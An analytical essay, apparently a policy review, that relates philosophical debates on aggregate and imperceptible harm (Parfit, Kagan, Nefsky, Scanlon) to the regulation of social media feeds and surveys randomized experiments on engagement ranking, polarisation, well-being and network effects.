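1. Pain can't get worse by an amount that the person in pain is unable to notice.
2. If pain is no worse at one stage than at the stage before, and no worse at the next stage than at that one, then it is no worse at the last stage than at the first.
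3. No victim can notice a single turn of the switch.
4. After a thousand turns, each victim's pain is much worse than it was at the start.

The first three claims imply that a thousand turns leave the pain no worse than before, which contradicts the fourth. Claims 3 and 4 are part of the story, so either claim 1 or claim 2 must be false.

Parfit thinks a pain can get slightly worse without the sufferer noticing. People make small mistakes when they report their experiences, so they could also be slightly wrong about how bad a pain is. If so, each torturer in his example adds a tiny amount to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total equals what he used to inflict on one. Somebody who denies that pain can get worse unnoticed must admit that a thousand acts can together make it much worse although none of them makes it worse. Parfit thinks the torturers would still be acting wrongly,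 because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

This appeal to sets of acts is the weaker part of the argument. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the group that does the harm. She notes that Parfit later admitted his principles for deciding who belongs to the group left out the people he wanted to include.

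Parfit also describes a case in which only one torturer comes to work one morning, when the victims already happen to be in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, and nobody notices the effect. Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed and didn't consider their view implausible.

Ignoring tiny chances is a related mistake. It is a more obvious one because a very small chance is plainly still a chance, while Parfit grants that an imperceptible benefit may not be a benefit. Tiny chances add up, as they do with rare chatbot failures. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would cause a catastrophe, and there were many reactors, a catastrophe would soon happen.

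Many everyday cases don't depend on imperceptible pain either. Parfit imagines a commuter who saves some time by driving instead of taking the bus, but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. The delays add up to about 33 minutes, though few of those people would think theirs worth mentioning. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same question about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Besides killing people, both are said to have done slight, painless and unnoticed harm to many others. She agrees with Parfit that such effects count.

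### Car exhaust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm doesn't need imperceptible harms. For Feinberg, to harm someone is to invade one of their interests, such as their interest in staying healthy, and people can do this "singly or in groups and organizations". This allows for what he calls accumulative harm, which Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* explains as harm that many people's actions cause together, although no one person's action would be enough to cause it. For example, the exhaust from many cars can make the air unhealthy even though no single car emits enough to hurt anyone.

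A person whose lungs are damaged by car exhaust can notice the harm, but it is hard to find somebody to blame, since each driver can point out that the air would have been just as bad without them. If the law prohibited only acts that are harmful on their own, every driver would go free, but prohibiting every act that adds to the pollution would ban driving. The obvious alternative is to limit total emissions and divide that limit among drivers, for instance through an emissions standard for each car.

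Kernohan argues that the leading theories of rights can't justify protecting people from accumulative public harms, and concludes that pollution rules should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead. If he is right, a regulator that looks only for violated rights will tend to miss these harms.

### Whether one contribution makes a difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that the drivers and the torturers are wrong about their own acts. In his main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect how many chickens a farm raises, but a shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to be raised. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

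Suppose the acts of n people produce a total harm B and a total benefit g. If each person has a 1 in n chance of triggering the whole harm, the expected value of one person's act is (g − B)/n. This is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit, however many people are involved.

This only works if some act could trigger the harm, and the torture machine seems to have no such trigger. Kagan finds imperceptible pain hard to believe in and argues that there must be one. If the victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at each setting, the answer is no at zero and yes at a thousand, so it must change somewhere, even if only from a confident no to a hesitant one. At least one turn of the switch therefore makes a difference to how the victim feels, and any given torturer might be responsible for it.

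Nefsky is the best-known critic of Kagan's argument. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, reports Nefsky's view that any thresholds are vague, so no single act ever determines whether one is crossed. Kagan's reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Nefsky argues that because this puzzle is unsolved, Kagan can't assume that there is a sharp line. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case, but that people may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold may do no harm that counts.

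Nefsky has another objection, which applies even where thresholds exist. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she compares Ms. Lavish, who takes her SUV out for fun most Sundays and flies constantly, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Suppose one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's. Kagan's method must treat the two drives alike, so either Lavish does nothing wrong or Green's rare outing is wrong too. Nefsky finds both verdicts implausible. She suggests that people have a duty to keep their emissions low enough over time, which a single drive doesn't usually violate.

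### When one company makes every contribution

Kagan and Nefsky are arguing about people who each control one small part of the total. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, says the problem arises when many people's choices could together prevent serious harm but one person's choice doesn't seem to change anything. A company that runs a feed, by contrast, changes billions of recommendations at once when it changes the ranking rule. Its choice is something like one between zero turns of the switch and a thousand, and nobody in this debate thinks those are equally good. If the effects of those recommendations build up in the same users, the company is in the position of a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who has no excuse on any of these theories.

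A company could still argue that a rival would do the same harm if it stopped. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and gives the example of a garment manufacturer that improves conditions for its workers. It would lose business to harsher competitors, so the workers might be no better off. Similarly, if one video app stopped playing the next clip automatically, some of its users might move to an app that still did. This excuse is stronger the more users would leave, but it works only for the company. A legislature can bind all the rivals at once, so the argument is, if anything, a reason to have a law.

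The debate matters more when a company's total effect on each user is tiny. If a feed made a hundred million people sadder by an amount that none of them could notice, the company would resemble the torturer who came to work alone, and many people would say it had done nothing wrong. But Kagan's argument suggests that such a case may be impossible. Suppose there are a thousand steps between contentment and misery, that a person would notice at least one of them, and that the hundred million users are spread evenly across the steps. Then moving everyone one step toward misery would make a noticeable, though perhaps slight, difference to about 100,000 people.

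### Small benefits add up too

Tiny benefits add up in the same way as tiny harms. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a thousand thirsty, wounded men in a desert. Each person's pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, perhaps too little to notice, but clearly everyone ought to contribute. So a regulator that counts the sleep people lose to a video app must also count the enjoyment that most viewers presumably got from the extra hours of watching, since adding up only the harms could also make a case against coffee, novels and football.

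This objection is correct, and it means that only a net harm can justify a rule. A popular product can still do net harm, because it should be compared with a realistic alternative. The harm and the benefit in Kagan's formula are both changes relative to what would otherwise have happened. To defend automatic playback, a company would have to show what that feature adds for users, not what the whole app is worth to them. If the feature mostly saves people from pressing a button, a small amount of lost sleep is enough to outweigh that benefit.

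### Persuasion is not an injury

Suppose a feed changes a million people's minds about immigration by showing them lawful arguments. According to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the only good reason to restrict someone's freedom is to prevent harm to others. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, argues that people who feel hurt by open and honest discussion "are not harmed" and have no claim to protection from it. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, treat the limits of harm as a serious problem for liberals, because too broad a definition would stop the principle from protecting freedoms such as speech.

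If changing one person's mind by lawful argument does no harm, changing a million minds the same way does none either. A government that could count changes of opinion as harm would also get to decide which opinions were harmful. This is a good reason to exclude lawful persuasion from calculations of aggregate harm, no matter how many people a system reaches.

Apart from changes in lawful opinion, most effects of a feed or a chatbot can still count as harm. Lost sleep is bad for people whatever the videos were about, and a wrong polling date can keep someone from voting whichever party they support. A regulator can measure both without judging anyone's views. Political hostility is harder to treat as harm because disliking the other party is lawful. The case for regulating it has to rest on results such as violence or discrimination, with evidence that the feed contributes to them. Even a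 rule about sleep alone may restrict how a company presents speech, so the harm should be large enough to justify the restriction.

### Many small burdens against one grave one

Some philosophers deny that small burdens on many people can outweigh a grave burden on one. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching, and most people seem to agree.

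Nefsky has used a similar case against expected-value reasoning. A thousand torturers hurt one victim, and each gets a massage for taking part, so the massages together might outweigh the pain. In the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that this is Scanlon's problem about weighing one person against many, and has nothing to do with whether small contributions matter. He adds that even a tiny pain can be a serious harm if it lasts for decades.

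Scanlon's view counts against fewer rules than it might seem to. When small effects build up in one person, that person has a grave burden, and nobody has to add up different people's losses. When a chatbot fails badly once in a million conversations, the victims are in the technician's position, and the view makes it harder to excuse their suffering by pointing to everyone else's convenience. (Without limits, the view would make this too hard, since driving also puts a few people at risk of death for the convenience of many.) The view counts against a rule only if preventing tiny losses for many people would seriously hurt someone. For instance, a limit on late-night use might deprive an isolated person of their only companionship. The sensible response is usually to let that person opt out. Most of the time, though, a rule would deprive other users of only a little entertainment and the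 company of some revenue, and neither loss is a grave burden.

### Which small harms a law may set aside

A law needs some threshold because regulators can't investigate everything, but it should apply that threshold after adding up the effects. Regulators can leave alone harms that are still small in total or that are outweighed by the benefits of the same feature. Lawful changes of opinion don't count as harm at any scale.

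A small average effect per use is a poor reason to ignore harm that builds up in one person, a severe failure that is rare per conversation but happens every day, or a slight shift that pushes some people past an important threshold, such as no longer being able to work. Losses of time, money and sleep also add up, even if nobody notices them. The European Commission's reading of Article 5 allows for harm that builds up in one person, but it is less suited to cases where several companies each contribute a little. If ten apps each reduce a teenager's sleep by six minutes a night, the teenager loses an hour, and each company can say that its own share is trivial.

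The remaining case is a feeling that gets worse by less than anyone can notice, without pushing anybody past a point that matters. Parfit would count this as harm, but many people wouldn't, and a legislature could reasonably refuse to ban a product on such a disputed basis. A minor requirement, such as making a feature easy to turn off, needs much less justification.

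## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Researchers can test whether a feed changes its users by altering the feeds of a randomly chosen group, leaving other people's alone, and comparing the two groups a few weeks or months later. Most of these experiments have looked for changes in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

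### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, so they want people to keep scrolling. That goal is too vague to settle which of two posts should come first, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, so platforms rank posts by predicted engagement instead. A post's score is a weighted sum, in which each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that action:

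score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. The formula covered ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter is now X, and its final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, according to the documentation for its newer code, xAI's *X algorithm*.

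The choice of weights strongly affects which posts rank highest. In the 2023 code, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores about 0.13. If the same user has a 1% chance of liking a post that insults their party and a 2% chance of replying angrily, that post scores 0.55 and appears well above the photo.

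People seem to reply to posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their own values. Posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). The values that X's algorithm amplified also correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), even though the accounts users followed mostly posted things in line with their values (0.30). The algorithm may therefore be learning from arguments that people get drawn into. But this evidence is correlational, and when the researchers repeated the study, they found a small positive match for Republicans.

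### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested more directly whether engagement ranking favours divisive posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a random order.

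The tweets the algorithm picked were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other party (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own.

Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed, though across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

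Ranking posts by what users say they want might not fix the problem. When the researchers simulated such a feed, it contained less anger and partisan hostility, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a real platform might do better.

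Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. A tweet that makes somebody think worse of Republicans for a minute may have no effect on what they think a week later. To find out whether such effects last, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure their views later.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users for three months during the 2020 US presidential election. They published the first results in 2023.

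In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their affective polarisation and views on political issues were still about the same as other users'.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but they were no less polarised. In another experiment, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users in their study. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation.

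These experiments are impressive, but they have important limitations. The best known is that the control group may not have seen Facebook's usual feed. Around the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking as an emergency measure against false claims of voter fraud. In a 2024 letter in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, which made the algorithm look better next to the chronological feed than it normally would have.

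This is a fair criticism of any claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, but a weaker criticism of the results on polarisation. If the emergency measures also made the ordinary feed less divisive, the experiment may have understated the benefit of switching to a chronological one. But nobody has shown that polarisation would have changed under the usual ranking, and Meta's measures less obviously explain why removing reshares or like-minded sources made no difference.

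These experiments are also limited because they started with people who had already used the platforms for years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that an experiment that demotes some posts still draws on what a user's connections share, which past ranking has helped shape. If an algorithm has already influenced whom someone follows, turning it off for three months may not undo much of that influence.

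### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About three quarters of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

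Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, much as in the Meta experiments. But turning it on made people's opinions more conservative. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
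- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. It seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Among people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Once someone follows an activist, the activist's posts appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

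This would explain why the Meta experiments found so little, but another possibility is that people who had gone out of their way to choose a chronological feed differ from other users. The researchers adjusted for differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the results held up. They couldn't adjust for personality, and they acknowledge that someone with a strong desire for control might react differently to the same posts.

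Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation. On a measure that combined it with party loyalty, the estimated changes were less than 0.005 standard deviations for both switches. So X's algorithm changed some political opinions without making people noticeably more hostile. The experiment also suggests that a ranking algorithm's effects can last after a user turns it off.

### Demoting hostile posts

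Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, for example, people on the chronological feed saw less incivility but more untrustworthy news. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content. (*Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.)

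The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as antidemocratic or hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

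The experiment took place in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. It lasted ten days. The researchers collected baseline data for the first three days and changed the feeds for the other seven. For one group, they pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure by 91%. Another group saw about eleven extra hostile posts a day. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

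By the end of the experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American public opinion, though this mostly reflects how slowly opinion changes. The estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

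In surveys shown inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated themselves about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated themselves about 5 points angrier. The researchers found no significant difference in emotions when they asked again after the experiment, so these effects probably didn't last. It's unclear how long the change in feelings toward the other party lasted, because the final survey was only a day after the experiment ended.

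Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. An engagement-ranked feed may therefore promote hostility partly because it promotes politics in general. Demoting the hostile posts also had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

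In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer and larger experiment than a one-week test on a single platform, covering Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries, and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five algorithms or to a control group with the platforms' ordinary feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, so it covered the presidential election and its aftermath.

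All five algorithms used language models or similar software to find posts that might improve relations between the parties. The table shows what each one did and how it changed affective polarisation, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Polarisation | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
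| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
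| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources with a mix of political leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |

In the researchers' pre-planned analysis of all five together, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth.

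The 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap is significant only at the 10% level, although the fall in the overall index, which also includes how comfortable people are having friends from each party, is significant at the 5% level. The 1.5 degrees is also not directly comparable with the 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, which was a change in warmth toward the other party. In the newer experiment, about half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler toward their own side. This reduces polarisation as researchers define it, but it isn't what most people would hope for from a friendlier feed.

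The algorithms had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising, since one of the algorithms added news to people's feeds. People became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, but they also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes.

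The effects on usage were small and mixed. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, an increase of roughly a tenth. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site.

#### How far to trust the result

The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one could easily be significant by chance. The estimates for all five algorithms are in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring. But they all use the same control group, so if that group happened to become unusually polarised, all five algorithms would appear to reduce polarisation. The agreement with earlier experiments is better evidence. Stray and colleagues cite a study by Levy in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other political side, and their polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations.

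The sample wasn't typical of the country. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and everyone had to use social media on a computer at least 30% of the time. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups, so the dropouts probably didn't create a false effect, but the people who stayed may respond differently from those who left.

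People had also used the new feeds for roughly three or four months, not six, when they reported their feelings. Technical delays meant that the new algorithms started between 6 September and 21 October, and the final survey took place in mid-January.

The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent an average of only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites. About half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total, so much of what they saw was probably unaffected. Changing their phone feeds as well might have had a larger effect, but it's hard to say how much larger, because the effect may not grow in proportion to exposure.

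Combining the five algorithms gave the researchers a better chance of detecting a small effect, but the average doesn't describe any one of them. The two best algorithms reduced polarisation by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the other three had no clear effect. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance. For instance, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two versions of Uprank Bridging.

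### Attention and well-being

None of the experiments on ranking found a lasting effect on well-being. Stray and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect. But people scroll for about as long after their feed is rearranged, so if the harm comes from time spent on social media, taking the feed away is a better test.

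In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues report an experiment with about 1,700 Facebook users. They paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, and their views on policy became less polarised, although their feelings toward the other party didn't change significantly.

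A larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller benefits. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a measure of happiness, anxiety and depression, compared with people who left for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. These numbers may be slightly too high, because participants knew they had left the platform and knew what the researchers were looking for.

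Deactivation experiments also can't show whether ranking causes the harm, because people who leave Facebook lose their friends' messages, local groups and event invitations as well as the ranking algorithm. A small average gain is consistent with some people being much better off and others being lonelier.

The best evidence that people scroll more than they want to comes from an experiment on about 2,000 smartphone users, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe in *Digital Addiction* (2022). Some participants got an app that let them set daily limits on their future use. They weren't paid to use it, but they cut their time on Facebook, Instagram and similar apps by about 16%, or roughly 20 minutes a day. The researchers paid other participants to cut back for three weeks, and those participants were still using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media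 use is habit-forming. The researchers used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

That figure depends heavily on the model, but the result from the limits does not. If people choose to restrict themselves when given the means, then by their own standards they scroll too much. It is less clear how much of the extra time comes from ranking. Users on Meta's chronological feeds spent much less time there, but those feeds may have been less useful as well as less engaging.

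None of these experiments changed the ranking of a short-video feed such as TikTok's, where the next clip starts automatically and people choose less of what they see. Changing the ranking there could have larger effects.

### How much a feed changes one user

The Meta experiments are mostly consistent with the later ones on polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027, less than a quarter of that size, so the earlier experiment could easily have missed it. Gauthier and colleagues' estimates are more precise, but judging by their reported P-values, the margin of error is still around 0.03 standard deviations, which is just about large enough for them to have missed an effect of this size too.

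The experiments also made different comparisons. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues compared the platforms' existing feeds with feeds designed to be less hostile. They found that the content of a feed affects how people feel about the other party, and that platforms could reduce hostility a little without losing many users. These results don't show that engagement ranking has made people more hostile than a chronological feed would have. Guess, Gauthier and their colleagues made that comparison and found no such effect.

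The relevant comparison depends on what a regulator might require. Forcing platforms to offer a chronological feed would probably do little to reduce polarisation, at least among people who have used an algorithmic feed for years. There is somewhat better evidence for asking platforms to test rankings that make hostile political posts less prominent, but whoever decides which posts count as hostile would have a lot of power over speech.

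The effect on polarisation is tiny for any one user. Someone whose feelings toward the two parties differ by 40 degrees would end up with a gap of 38 or 39, which would not meet any legal test for significant harm to a person. The shift is about the same size as the one in the earlier anxiety example, so it could still matter across a large population. These experiments altered only a few thousand feeds, so it is hard to tell from them whether the effect would stay that size if everyone's feed changed.

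## Why tests on individual users do not settle the effect on a society

Most feed experiments estimate what happens to one user whose feed changes while the rest of the world stays the same. Changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect, a smaller one, or one in the opposite direction. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) calls the first change a local intervention and the second a global one. Inferring the effect of one from the other requires strong assumptions, which usually go unstated.

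In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman, Stephan Lewandowsky and four colleagues give four reasons why the effect measured on individual users may be a bad guide to the effect on a society. Some outcomes depend on how people affect each other, some effects don't reverse when their cause stops, causes and effects feed back on each other over time, and people in a treatment group influence people in the control group. They expect these problems mostly to make measured effects too small. If so, the null results from Meta's 2020 election experiments are weaker evidence that there was no harm than they seem.

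### The 61-million-person experiment

The best example of a collective outcome is a test that Facebook took part in during the US congressional elections of 2 November 2010. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the test. About 98% of the adult American users who logged in that day saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 1% saw the message without the pictures, and 1% saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

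People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, or about 60,000 extra votes. The version without faces had no detectable effect.

Most experiments would have measured only the direct effect, but Bond and colleagues also compared the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people who didn't. For each close friend who saw it, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Users had about ten close friends on average, so these small effects added up to roughly 280,000 more votes, making the total effect more than five times the direct one.

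Both numbers are quite uncertain. The standard error of the direct effect is 0.17 points, so the 60,000 could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000. To test the effect on friends, the researchers ran simulations that randomly shuffled the messages among users but kept the friendships the same. In 95% of these, the apparent effect per close friend was between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the actual estimate of 0.224 is only just outside the range expected from chance. If its margin of error is about as wide as that range, the 280,000 could be anywhere from under 100,000 to about half a million.

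A message to one close friend had more than half the effect of a message to the person themselves, which is also a little surprising. This may be because the message prompted people who were already going to vote to talk about it.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment, run on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to the full set of messages and 73.91% among people assigned to none, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimated effect to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). The estimated effect was 90,000 votes directly and another 180,000 through close friends, so the total this time was three times the direct effect.

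The effect on friends was smaller in 2012 (0.10 points per close friend) but less likely to be a fluke, since it fell outside the range that contained 99% of the simulations. The banner at the top of the page had this effect, but stories about friends' voting that appeared lower down, among other posts, had no detectable effect on recipients' close friends.

Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that an online message can spread through friends, and that an ordinary trial would miss most of its effect. But they tested a one-day appeal to do something most people approve of, so they don't show whether hostility toward the other party spreads the same way.

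### When the control group is affected too

Nearly all the friends of people in Facebook's control group had seen the voting message, so friends were equally likely to encourage people in the control and treatment groups to vote. Comparing the two groups therefore left out the influence of friends.

When researchers switch a few users to a chronological feed, an algorithm still partly determines what those users see. Some posts reach them only because the algorithm showed the posts to a friend, who then shared them.

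Technology companies have known for years that tests on individual users can mismeasure a change's effect when users influence one another. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes two parallel tests of the same change on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. One randomly assigned individual users to the change, and the other assigned whole clusters of connected users. With individual assignment, users who had the change could influence users who didn't by sharing things with them, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

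Because friends influence each other, giving a new feed to everyone can have a different effect per person than a trial on a few users measures. In a simple model, the feed directly changes each user's hostility by an amount d, and each person also moves by a fraction s of the average change among their friends. If one user in a thousand gets the feed, their friends hardly change, so a trial measures d. If everyone gets it, each person's total change x is d + sx, so x = d/(1 − s). The total is twice the trial result if s is 0.5, and five times the trial result if s is 0.8. If people react against their friends, s is negative, and at −0.5 the total is two thirds of the trial result.

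A trial on scattered individuals provides no information about how strongly friends influence each other. That influence can magnify a small direct effect, but if the direct effect is zero, the total effect is also zero.

### Effects that last, and effects that take time

Suppose researchers asked people who had used the language app Duolingo for years to stop for a week, then tested how well they spoke the language. The users would have forgotten very little, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use this example to explain hysteresis, in which removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. The experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off fits this explanation well.

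Short trials can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Long-term smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would suggest that smoking keeps people calm and slim. The health benefits of quitting appear only much later.

Recommender systems add a feedback loop. YouTube's recommendations may change what a user likes, and the user's new tastes then change the recommendations. A researcher who compares the user's choices with the recommendations at one moment can't tell which shaped the other.

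Both problems can arise even when people don't influence each other, so assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed wouldn't solve them. Solving them would take longer trials, preferably with people new to the platform.

### What a trial leaves unchanged

A senator with a million followers has no reason to write differently if researchers demote hostile posts for a thousand users, but might if the platform demoted them for everyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and others, who measured a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received. News outlets and video creators also have reasons to produce what the ranking promotes. If they adapt to a feed, the change in what they produce may affect people who never open the app, and no experiment on a few thousand feeds could detect this.

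Trials on individual users also leave unchanged what everyone else is using. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 students at US colleges. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the person answering. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users $6. The answers could affect real payments, which gave the students a reason to be honest.

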